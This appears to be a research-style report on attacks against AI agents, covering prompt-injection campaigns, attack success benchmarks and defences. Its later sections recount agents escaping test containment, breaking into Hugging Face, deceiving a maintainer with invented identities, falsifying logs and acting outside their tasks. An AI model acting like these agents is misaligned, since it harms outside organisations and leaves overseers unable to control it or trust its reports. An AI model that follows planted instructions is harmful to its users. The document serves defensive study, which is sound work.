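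The suspected North Korean group that Google calls MIDNIGHT NEPTUNE tampered with AI agents after it had already broken into its targets' systems. It attacked cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe, first using fake recruiters to trick people into running malicious scripts. The attackers then reached internal code repositories and changed the settings files for Claude Code. Help Net Security reports that starting the agent after that would download a backdoor called SOMBERMEME. This gave the attackers a way to spread and keep their access. The altered settings worked through the software around the model, so better refusal training would not have stopped them.

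Other attackers have used the same method on a larger scale. The Mini Shai-Hulud campaign compromised about 323 npm packages in May 2026. Its malware added commands to the configuration of coding agents and editors that reran its password-stealing program whenever the programmer started work, and it searched the machine for other projects to infect. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Coding Tools Now a Prime Target for Threat Actors, Google Warns* describes a criminal group, UNC6780, whose malware adds or changes files in the hidden folders that coding assistants use. The group also collects credentials for AI tools and sells them to other criminals.

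Attackers have also written instructions for the models themselves, though there is less evidence that these worked. In July 2025, an attacker inserted text into an official release of the Amazon Q coding extension that directed the agent to delete local files and cloud resources. Amazon determined that a syntax error prevented the malicious code from running.

In February 2026, the security company Socket reported SANDWORM_MODE, a campaign using at least 19 malicious npm packages. The Hacker News' *Malicious npm Packages Harvest Crypto Keys, CI Secrets, and API Tokens* (2026) describes a component that connected coding assistants to a rogue tool server. The server offered three harmless-looking tools, each with hidden instructions to collect passwords and keys for later theft. In May, Socket found TrapDoor, another campaign, with 34 malicious packages. According to Bitcoinist's *Crypto Developers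 Under Siege As 'TrapDoor' Malware Hits Supply Chain*, its hidden instructions were meant to make Claude and Cursor run a supposed security scan that would find secrets and send them out. In both campaigns, the packages also stole credentials with ordinary code, so a theft from an infected machine wouldn't prove that an assistant had followed the hidden instructions.

The security company Forever Security reports a case closer to a successful injection. It found a file of instructions for agents, disguised as engineering notes, planted in a customer's downloads folder. TechRadar's *AI agents tricked by a rogue downloads file into running dangerous malware* reports that the instructions were to install malware and send out login tokens, and that the company stopped the attack before it did meaningful damage. In its own tests, Forever Security got the same method to work on Codex and Claude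 Code. It couldn't determine how the file reached the customer's machine, and the account of the attack is the company's own.

Legitimate companies also inject prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that the Chinese cloud company sent AI agents prompts designed to extract local data and the agents' operating instructions. The prompts were part of the company's anti-abuse measures, and Alibaba Cloud says it will stop sending them. A company may have a legitimate interest in identifying automated visitors, but an agent's owner would have trouble telling the company's prompts from a thief's.

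An incident can also be mistaken for agent compromise because the victim was using an AI tool. In 2025, a group with suspected links to North Korea stole millions of dollars in cryptocurrency after a developer opened a malicious archive in an AI-assisted code editor. The Hacker News' *UNC4899 Breached Crypto Firm After Developer AirDropped Trojanized File to Work Device* (2026) quotes Google's account, in which the developer used the editor to work with the files and eventually ran the malicious code. That account doesn't show that the attackers controlled the AI, and the developer might have run the same file in any editor.

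None of these cases involved a documented large loss that began with injected text alone. Attackers may have had little need for injection, since stolen passwords and malicious packages already work well. Some injections may also have gone unnoticed, because a hijacked agent's actions look like normal use. Criminal interest seems to be growing. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals are developing injection tools to target agents.

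### What limits the damage

The agent's permissions limit what an attacker can do with it. An agent that can't write to a company's backups can't erase them, whatever instructions it receives. Copilot could read everything the employee could, which made EchoLeak serious, but the flaw did not let an attacker delete the organisation's files. An agent may be able to exceed its permissions if it finds other credentials, such as a password left in a project folder.

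An attacker can reach far more victims at once by corrupting a component that many agents already use than by publishing an imitation. On 29 October 2026, a tampered version of the Claude Code extension appeared on Open VSX, a marketplace that supplies editors such as Cursor and Windsurf. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) reports that the extension installed a backdoor as soon as the editor loaded it. Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 of its users were affected. By contrast, the fake npm package from 2025 had 435 downloads before npm removed it, while the real Claude Code package had more than five million a week.

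Agents that exchange messages could spread a compromise even if they share no component. Suppose each hijacked email assistant passes the attack to an average of 0.5 other email assistants and 0.6 coding agents, and each hijacked coding agent passes it to 0.5 other coding agents and 0.6 email assistants. An outbreak among email assistants alone would die out, because each one infects fewer than one other. With both kinds connected, each hijacked agent infects 1.1 others, so the outbreak grows by 10% each round. Matsuoka makes the same point with different invented rates, which give a growth factor of 1.092. In that example, isolating the agents from outside content and preventing hostile instructions from persisting reduces the factor to 0.381, so the outbreak dies out. Both examples illustrate how connections between agents can matter, but their rates aren't measurements of real systems.

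The longer a compromise goes undetected, the longer the attacker can use the access. The tampered Claude Code extension was available in Cursor's marketplace for about 11 hours. The fake npm package went online in August 2025, and Safety identified it on 27 October. Removing the component may not end the attack, because the extension's backdoor was built to survive a restart. Agents can also make detection harder. In Tenet's demonstration, the agent told the analyst that it had resolved the problem, and security software on the machine would normally treat its actions as authorised.

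A more capable model lets an attacker achieve more with a short instruction. The Nx malware could prompt an agent to search for sensitive files, so the attacker didn't need to know where each victim kept them. A model as capable as GPT-6 Astra could in principle go on to attack the rest of the network, though a hijacked commercial agent would usually still have the safeguards that AISI switched off for its tests.

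## How often do takeovers succeed, and what reduces the damage?

Almost all published success rates for hijacking agents come from tests in which the tester gives an agent an ordinary task, plants an instruction in material the agent will read, and checks whether the agent follows that instruction. The attack success rate is either the share of single attempts that work or the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt works. The two figures can differ widely for the same model, so a rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts.

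*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande et al., 2026) describes 100 such scenarios built at Google DeepMind. In one, a user asks the agent to book a tutoring session, and text planted in the booking tool's reply instructs the agent to record medical readings with an unrelated tool. The attack counts as a success only if the agent uses that tool with almost exactly the details the attacker wanted. A model might refuse to steal a password because it recognises theft, but still obey strangers in general. The researchers made the planted instructions mostly harmless so that they could measure that obedience separately.

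Testers also need to measure how much of the user's own work the agent still finishes. An email assistant that stopped at every message from an outsider would be very hard to hijack but nearly useless.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who adapt

The best-known early test, AgentDojo, appeared in 2024. It gives agents everyday tasks and plants attacks that testers wrote in advance. By mid-2025 these fixed attacks no longer worked on new frontier models, but that autumn researchers began testing attackers who adapt. According to Kurakin and colleagues, one group used a language model to rewrite failed attacks and raised the success rate against twelve popular defences from nearly 0% to over 90%. In a public contest run by the security company Gray Swan, people wrote their own attacks and consistently found ways past frontier models' defences.

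The contest's attacks are now outdated too. Fewer than 1% succeed when testers replay them against recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude, but a real attacker can write new ones.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, measured how much more often injections succeed when an attacker can revise them. They collected injections that a deployed browser agent had encountered on real websites and tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. The original injections worked on between 0.49% and 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. The researchers then let an automated attacker revise each failed injection using feedback from the agent, up to 64 attempts in all. The success rate rose to between 30.66% and 95.41%. A company that tested only the original injections would have underestimated the adaptive attacker's success rate by a factor of at least 15.

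Success rates also depended on the attacker's goal. Against Claude Sonnet 5, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 40.57% of tasks where it only had to change the agent's answer, but in 7.90% of tasks where it had to make the agent alter something, such as a file or a setting. Misleading a user may therefore be easier than getting an agent to act, at least with the more resistant models.

Kurakin and colleagues used a stronger attacker, a group of 16 AI agents that shared notes and had up to 320 attempts per scenario. Of the several models they ran it with, Gemini 4 Argon was the most effective. As the defender, Argon withstood 150 attempts in every scenario when Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked, but in only 87% of scenarios when another copy of Argon attacked. An agent's resistance score can therefore go out of date when a better attacking model appears, even if the agent hasn't changed.

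Agent compromise is also connected to misuse, because criminals could use a capable model to write injections. Argon scored highest of the five attacking models on ExploitBench, which tests exploit writing. The researchers think skill at writing exploits is correlated with skill at writing injections, but five models are too few to establish this. GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as Gemini 3.8 Flash on ExploitBench but was only slightly better at attacking Argon.

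### The newest figures

Anthropic publishes the most detailed figures in its models' system cards. *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes the company's comparison of several developers' models on a Gray Swan benchmark, and VentureBeat reports results for two earlier Claude models. The table combines these results with those from the two studies of adaptive attackers. The figures for Opus 4.6, Opus 4.8 in coding, and the DeepMind scenarios are for models without added safeguards.

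| Model | Test | One attempt | Repeated attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% within 15 |
| Muse Spark | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 16.5% within 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan benchmark | – | 20.0% within 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Coding | 7.03% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 |
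| Claude Sonnet 5 | BrowseSafe++ | 2.05% | 30.66% within 64 |
| GPT-5.5 | BrowseSafe++ | 0.49% | 65.23% within 64 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | DeepMind scenarios | – | 13% within 150, 34% within 320 |
| GLM-5.3 | DeepMind scenarios | – | 99% within 150 |

The setting can matter as much as the model. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 takeover attempts in a restricted coding environment. In a graphical interface, attackers usually succeeded within 200 attempts, and safeguards reduced their success rate only to 57.1%. VentureBeat reports that safeguards cut the success rate of a single attempt against Opus 4.8 in coding to 2.09%.

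Anthropic also tested its models in browsers. With extended reasoning on and no safeguards, attacks succeeded 31.5% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 3.70% against Opus 5. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that the rate for Opus 5 fell to zero across 129 scenarios when Anthropic added two layers of protection, one that scans incoming material for hidden instructions and one that blocks dangerous actions. This is the best published result for a browser agent, but zero successes in 129 scenarios is statistically compatible with about 2% of similar scenarios being vulnerable.

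More capable models don't always resist attacks better. In the same browser test, attacks succeeded 29.7% of the time against Mythos 5 and 0.93% against Sonnet 5. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark that tested 19 models in 41,824 runs, found that greater capability alone does not make a model robust. Resistance can also fall from one version to the next. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *Claude Opus 4.8* that this model was somewhat worse at resisting injection than its predecessor, probably because Anthropic had removed some of the relevant training to avoid making it dishonest.

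Resisting injected instructions is also a separate skill from refusing malicious users. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. However, when Anthropic tested it as an agent without added safeguards, it refused users' malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

Comparisons between different developers' models are rough. Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned by attacking Claude models, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), so it may be less effective against other models. Baek and colleagues found that studies of agent security measure success in different ways and seldom test defences against attackers who adapt. Buyers should therefore compare models within one test rather than across several.

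### What repeated attempts do to a small risk

Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others. One attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, the figure is about 10%. To get an even chance, the attacker needs about 69 attempts in the first case and 693 in the second. Anthropic has called a 1% success rate against its browser agent a "meaningful risk".

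The attacker can also spread attempts across many victims. Someone who emails 1,000 companies once each, with a 0.1% chance of hijacking each company's agent, has a 63% chance of hijacking at least one. *AgentCanary* (2026), a paper on a framework for testing agents, similarly concludes that even moderate success rates add up to a substantial risk as agents interact with outside material more often.

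The formula is only a rough guide because attempts are rarely independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes a Gray Swan test in which attackers succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of single attempts. The formula predicts success rates of 38% after ten attempts and 99% after 100, but the actual rates were 33.6% and 63%.

A likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. If half of all agents fall to 2% of attempts and the other half never fall, the average success rate is 1%. After 100 attempts on a randomly chosen agent, the chance of at least one success would be 43%, compared with 63% if every agent fell to 1% of attempts. More attempts would never raise that chance above 50%. The average rate therefore understates the risk to the weaker agents and overstates it for the rest.

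An attacker who learns from earlier attempts can succeed more often than the formula predicts. Attacks on Argon succeeded in 13% of DeepMind's scenarios within 150 attempts. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that would imply about 26% within 320 attempts, but the actual figure was 34%. Some of that difference may be luck, since there were only 100 scenarios. The tests on Gemini 3.8 Flash are a clearer example. Flash withstood all 150 attempts in 35% of scenarios when the attacker started each scenario without saved strategies, but in only 5% when the attacker could reuse what had worked in earlier ones.

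Defenders can learn as well. After Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its servers, sending the same email again no longer worked. Real attackers may also get less feedback than attackers in tests do, though they can practise on their own copy of a commercial agent before targeting a victim.

### Training and detectors

Developers can reduce p by training a model on attacks that have worked, and the variety of attacks seems to matter more than the number. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology trained two copies of a small model, each on successful attacks from a different automated tool. One tool supplied 7,132 attacks and the other 4,282. The copy trained on the larger set did worse, failing as many as 19 of 40 difficult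 test cases, compared with 11 for the other copy. The researchers suspect that the larger set consisted mainly of rewordings of a few attacks. The test was small, but they saw the same pattern in three of their four comparisons.

The PIPETTE training method rewards the attacking tool for finding new techniques and teaches the agent to check whether each action serves the user's request. After training, standard fixed attacks succeeded less than 0.5% of the time. Attackers who could adapt over about 250 tries still succeeded in up to 10% of the 40 difficult cases. The training did not visibly reduce the agent's usefulness. It completed 61.86% of ordinary tasks before training and 64.95% afterwards.

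Detectors, which are classifiers that screen what an agent reads, can interfere more with an agent's work, because some discard any document they flag. In the same research, a detector called PromptGuard blocked slightly more of one type of attack than PIPETTE did, but the agent it protected finished only 16.19% of users' tasks, because the discarded documents also held information the agent needed. An attacker who can't hijack such an agent may still be able to stop it from working.

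False alarms cause a similar loss even when nobody is attacking. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra, used as a detector, wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of clean pages. If one page in 1,000 contains an injection, that error rate would produce about 140 false alarms for every real attack. A small detector they trained for the task flagged only 1.35% of clean pages in their original web format and up to 7.40% in other formats. It was also far cheaper to run.

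A separate check is still worthwhile, because a model may follow an attack that it can detect. In about 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the page as an attack when researchers asked it only to classify the page. However, *INFUSE* reports that classifiers built to keep chatbot conversations safe work poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings. Of the defences tested in that paper, stricter standing instructions to the agent helped most, though their effect on useful work varied between models.

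### Designs that limit the damage

Training and detectors make a hijacking less likely, but they don't limit what a successful attacker can do. Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of being hijacked in a year, and a hijacking would cost its owner $1 million, for an expected loss of $100,000. A better detector that halved the chance would reduce the expected loss to $50,000. Restricting the agent so that a hijacking could cost at most $10,000 would reduce the expected loss to at most $1,000, even if the chance stayed at 10%. If the hijacking were certain, the owner would still lose at most $10,000.

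The simplest restriction is least privilege, which means giving an agent only the access its job requires. Finer rules can control how the agent uses each tool, for example by allowing it to send email only within the company. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov et al., 2026) cites research in which such rules reduced attack success to nearly zero. But someone has to write the rules, and they can't list every legitimate input in advance, such as every place a travel assistant might need to look up.

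AgentGuardian is designed to reduce this work by learning the rules. During a trial period, it records which tools an agent uses, with what inputs and in what order. Later, it raises an alert or stops the agent when the agent departs from that pattern. This works only if nobody attacks the agent during the trial. Unusual but legitimate requests may also trigger a block, so a company would need a way to approve exceptions.

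CaMeL, a design by Debenedetti and colleagues, separates the trusted plan from untrusted content. If a user asks an agent to find a supplier's address in an email and send an invoice there, the system fixes the steps from the request before the agent reads the email, so text in the email can't add a step that deletes files. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of data came from and controls what the agent may do with it, which applies Hardy's idea of capabilities to an agent's data. The email could still contain a false address, and the agent would send the invoice there unless a rule prevented it.

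Microsoft's FIDES also controls where information can flow. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, it prevents indirect prompt injection deterministically, meaning the protection doesn't depend on a model's judgement. That is a stronger guarantee than a low attack success rate in a test, because clever wording can't get around a rule that the surrounding software enforces. But the guarantee covers only what the rules forbid, so an outsider's text can still influence a payment if the rules allow it.

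These designs also make agents less flexible. Abaev and colleagues criticise most of them for requiring developers to set the permitted sequence of actions before deployment, which makes it hard for agents to handle unexpected situations. For example, when the programmer asks an agent to update software by following a supplier's web page, the agent can't know all the steps until it has read the page.

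An owner who needs that flexibility can instead isolate the agent by running it on a separate machine with no valuable credentials and few network connections. The agent can then follow the supplier's instructions, and a hijacking would expose only what is on that machine. Isolation also adds work, because someone has to check the finished work and then move it off the machine.

Human approval can stop a harmful action that the other measures allow, if the agent waits for an answer. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* (2026) describes an assessment of 100 agents, 38% of which complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. An approval screen should show the exact change, not the agent's summary, because an agent can misreport what it has done, as one did in the Ghostjacking demonstration. People will stop reading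 requests if there are too many, so owners should save approval for actions that are rare and hard to undo.

### Can prompt injection be solved?

According to the technology blog SuperAlign, the NCSC has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved within models because they can't reliably separate data from instructions. The Decoder reports that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

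SQL injection has a complete fix, because a database can keep commands separate from users' text, however an attacker words that text. Training only makes a model less likely to follow an attacker's instructions, and the attacker can keep searching for wording that works.

One reason for optimism is how quickly the results have improved. Within a few model versions, and with the extra layers added, Anthropic cut the success rate of attacks on its browser agent from almost a third to zero in its own tests. But success rates on earlier tests also fell to nearly zero before stronger attackers raised them again. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on hardening the model alone.

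The stronger argument is that an owner doesn't need a perfect model. Companies have never stopped every employee from falling for phishing emails, but they can limit what one employee's account can do. Similarly, an agent that reads outsiders' emails but can only draft replies for a person to check is reasonably safe even if attackers sometimes hijack it. This argument is convincing for agents with narrow jobs, but much weaker for a general assistant that reads anything, holds private data and sends messages on its own, because its usefulness depends on the same access an attacker needs.

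Most agents on the market are closer to the general assistant. In the assessment of 100 agents, 98% met all three conditions of Willison's lethal trifecta, and 83% of the defences that vendors claimed had not been independently verified. These figures measure exposure, not successful attacks. Only 11 of the agents combined a large attack surface with strong defences, and most of those were business products that inherited their access controls from older software.

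## What goes wrong when an agent is misconfigured and nobody attacks it?

An agent with broad access can also do damage when nobody has planted instructions for it, as in the example of the coding agent that found a stray key and deleted live customer records.

Harm from a misconfigured agent usually develops in four steps. An operator gives the agent a task that counts as finished only when the agent reaches a goal. The obvious approach fails, and the model is capable and persistent enough to look for another. The agent has wider access than the operator intended, so the new approach takes it somewhere it should not go. Monitoring then detects the problem too late, or nobody acts on it.

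A firm that rents an agent controls most of this chain. It writes the task, grants the access, and decides who watches the agent and who can stop it. It can switch models but can't retrain them. A developer that tests its own model controls all of it, including the training that made the model persistent.

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents. A fifth get stuck, 1% of those go beyond their limits, half of these find an opening, and monitoring stops nine out of ten in time. On average, one agent does harm (10,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 1). Halving any factor in this product halves the expected harm, so an operator that can't change the model can still reduce harm by restricting access or improving monitoring. The calculation assumes that each agent acts alone, but in July 2026, OpenAI's agents shared what they found, and one agent's success became available to hundreds of others.

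### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model could attack software. It had trained the research model to be highly persistent and did not intend to release it. The test, ExploitGym, gives each agent a program with a known flaw, which the agent must exploit to recover hidden data. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents, some for days, without its classifiers. It meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from one another.

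Many of the agents had a task that may have been impossible. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These unsolved tasks were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed among themselves, so each was about 47 times as likely to come up as a task that some model had solved. Agents were also more likely to join these discussions the longer OpenAI let them work.

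The containment failed when agents exploited flaws in the systems around them and reached the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of what the agents did next. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study the risks of advanced AI, and spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents later attacked Hugging Face.

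Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of the server processes that handle Hugging Face's datasets. They obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. According to OpenAI, they went from a single server process to administrator-level access in several parts of Hugging Face's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

Hugging Face's customers suffered much less damage than this access might suggest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence of tampering with its public models and datasets. Its investigators later reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents reached no customer content except five datasets that appeared to relate to ExploitGym or a similar test. An attacker who had the same access and wanted to do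 harm could have done much more.

### Why the agents did it

Hugging Face's investigators thought the agents were looking for the test's solutions, and OpenAI also describes the attack as an attempt to find answers online. But Wijk and colleagues conclude from the agents' messages and written reasoning that they attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automatic scorer worked. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task, but they expected the scorer to reject answers obtained in the wrong way.

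Hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems to get around such a check, but OpenAI had not switched one on. The agents could have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. If this account is right, keeping the solutions off Hugging Face would not have removed their motive.

Transcripts published a month after the early reports show that the agents acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. ExploitGym's instructions allowed them to use only the specified flaw. They joined the attack anyway, often because they reasoned that helping the other agents was worthwhile. Of the 533 agents already active on the message board when the attack began, more than 90% took part. The early reports had made the agents sound more innocent. Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's technical report, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying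 to break things", and Fortune concluded that it didn't know it was hacking.

Many agents also accepted assignments from other agents they knew nothing about. Nobody outside OpenAI was directing them, but an outsider who had found the message board might have been able to. Misconfiguration can therefore expose a group of agents to a takeover that spreads from one agent to the next.

The investigators' figures are approximate. They had about 1,300 transcripts, far too many to read in six days, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although Sol had taken part in the attack. About 7% of the transcripts also contained records that agents had falsified. All the falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious tests, and the agents' reasoning suggested that they were meant to fool the scorer rather than people. Still, a security team can't rely on an agent's log if the agent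 can change it.

### Warnings that did not stop the test

OpenAI had several chances to intervene. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents using an earlier message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, and staff traced the activity to ExploitGym, but the employees on call advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 4 July, the agents' traffic crashed an internal service, and the next day investigators discovered that agents had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took the service offline, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were on the internet again a day later.

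Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI received an alert about its own systems on 19 July and connected the two cases the next day, nine days after agents began breaking into Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI made this public on 21 July. By then, Hugging Face had reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

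Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The 27 June alert was one it failed to act on. The tool worked, and staff identified the right test two weeks before the attack, but they did not stop it. OpenAI says its incident response leaders had not understood how significant the communication between agents was.

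Faster detection doesn't fully solve this problem. IBTimes UK describes another incident from California's lawsuit against OpenAI, in which an agent escaped its test environment on 20 September and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly noticed within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. That is far better than nine days but still long enough for a fast agent to do serious damage, so an operator should let the monitoring system pause a risky run before a person reviews it.

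### AISI's July tests

AISI had a similar incident in the same month, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access. It was comparing two cyber ranges and ran seven models on them, for a total of 122 runs. AISI's *Incident Report* says that it gave the agents access so they could download tools, and that it disabled the developers' cyber classifiers.

In 10 of the 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run.

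| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about 21% of its runs and Sol in about 3%. These rates are poor estimates of how often either model would do so elsewhere, because the runs were not independent. One Mythos 5 agent was responsible for most of the activity, and it left public messages and accounts that later agents found and used.

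In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project that other people use. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several online identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When somebody objected in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm. AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that the outcome depended on alert people rather than any technical barrier.

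On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and stopped every run within an hour, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The alert came from AISI's general security monitoring because nobody had set up monitoring for the test itself.

Several mistakes contributed. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it couldn't solve the task without going out of bounds. AISI had also never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary for models with safety training. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and did not reconsider this soon enough. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because some agents did the same when they had all the information they needed.

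AISI is now restricting network access in its ranges, adding monitoring that can block an action during a test, and checking that each task has a solution. An ordinary firm could do all three. Checking the task probably takes the least work, and firms may be the least likely to think of it. An agent has less reason to look for a way around its limits if it can report that a task can't be done and have that accepted as a result.

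AISI later studied the same behaviour in a full simulation, where the agents could not reach anybody real. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) reports that an early version of Astra, with its cyber classifiers off, attacked targets outside its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Nobody had asked for these attacks, which went through software that the targets relied on. The figures count completed attacks, so they depend on both a model's tendency to leave its task and its ability to carry out an attack. Astra is much better at hacking, which may explain some of the difference.

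### How the known cases compare

The three break-ins Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), and a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September, news outlets reported that an OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government health database. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* dates the intrusion to June, before the attack on Hugging Face.

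| Case | Setting | Mistake | Harm | Time to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | OpenAI's internal cyber test | Isolation failed, and staff let the test continue after warnings | Loss of credentials, internal data and private code | Eight days after the attack ended |
| Open-source project | AISI's cyber test | Open internet access, unclear limits and no live monitoring | None found | Less than a month |
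| Three organisations | Security exercises with Anthropic's models | An environment described to the models as offline had a live connection | Three break-ins, and malicious code on 15 systems | Up to four months |
| Australian health database | OpenAI's testing and development, according to California | Too few safeguards and too little oversight, according to California | Access to non-public data | About three months |

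In another case, one of Meta's models accessed the internet on its own and hacked another company, according to an August news report carried by SHOOTonline, *Meta says its AI model hacked another company* (2026).

The delays matter because victims need to change their passwords and check their systems. Hugging Face didn't have to wait for OpenAI, since it had caught the intruders itself. But an organisation with weaker monitoring may learn of a break-in only if the agent's operator notices it and tells them.

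### Was the operator or the model at fault?

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta argues that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight, while assuring the public that it had strong safeguards. He also argues that talk of rogue AI distracts from a company that put growth ahead of safety.

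The state alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, whereas IBTimes UK reports that the company had disclosed 27 such incidents. The larger figure counts any loss of control, whether or not it led to a successful attack. California wants the court to treat OpenAI's conduct as a public nuisance and an unfair business practice. It is seeking a court order to change how the company works, as well as penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from practices he considers risky. No court has ruled on the allegations.

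NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The company told the Associated Press that it had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions or goals. Its technical report attributes the attack to a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. OpenAI accepts that its controls failed, but it explains much of what happened by the models' behaviour.

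California has the better argument on whether OpenAI could have foreseen the attack. Agents had been leaving each other messages since May and had taken over an internal service in June, so another escape was hardly a surprise. It doesn't help OpenAI much that other labs have the same problem, because a problem the whole industry knows about is easier to foresee.

California's explanation based on company culture is less convincing. AISI has no product to sell and exists to find dangerous behaviour, yet it also gave capable agents open internet access without live monitoring. This suggests that testers in general underestimated what the newest models would do. Whether OpenAI misled the public is a separate question that depends on what the company knew when it made its promises.

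The models contributed too. OpenAI's agents departed from explicit instructions, so clearer instructions alone would probably not have prevented the attack. OpenAI traced some of this behaviour to training, in which models had earned rewards for solving tasks by forbidden means. In one training run, agents probed the systems around them increasingly often.

Either effective isolation or models that stayed within their task would alone have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, so it is most accurate to say that the faulty isolation and the models' behaviour both caused it. OpenAI trained the models, built the environment and ran the test, so blaming the models doesn't shift responsibility away from the company.

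Responsibility is harder to assign when one organisation makes the model and another runs it. AISI made an operator's mistake when it failed to tell its agents not to contact outsiders. But no sensible employee would need to be told not to invent people and deceive a stranger, and an operator can reasonably expect a developer to train that behaviour out. If an agent rented by a firm caused an accident, the developer could likewise blame the firm for the access it had granted, while the firm could blame the developer for a model that ignored its limits.

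In another lawsuit, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. They allege, among other incidents, that Anthropic's models were involved in a false report to the Philadelphia police and in access to Georgia's vote count data behind a paywall.

### What the tests say about ordinary use

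A coalition of 15 states has also demanded answers from OpenAI. OpenAI used the experimental model only internally, although the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the company as having "released" it in July. The difference matters when estimating the danger from agents in ordinary offices.

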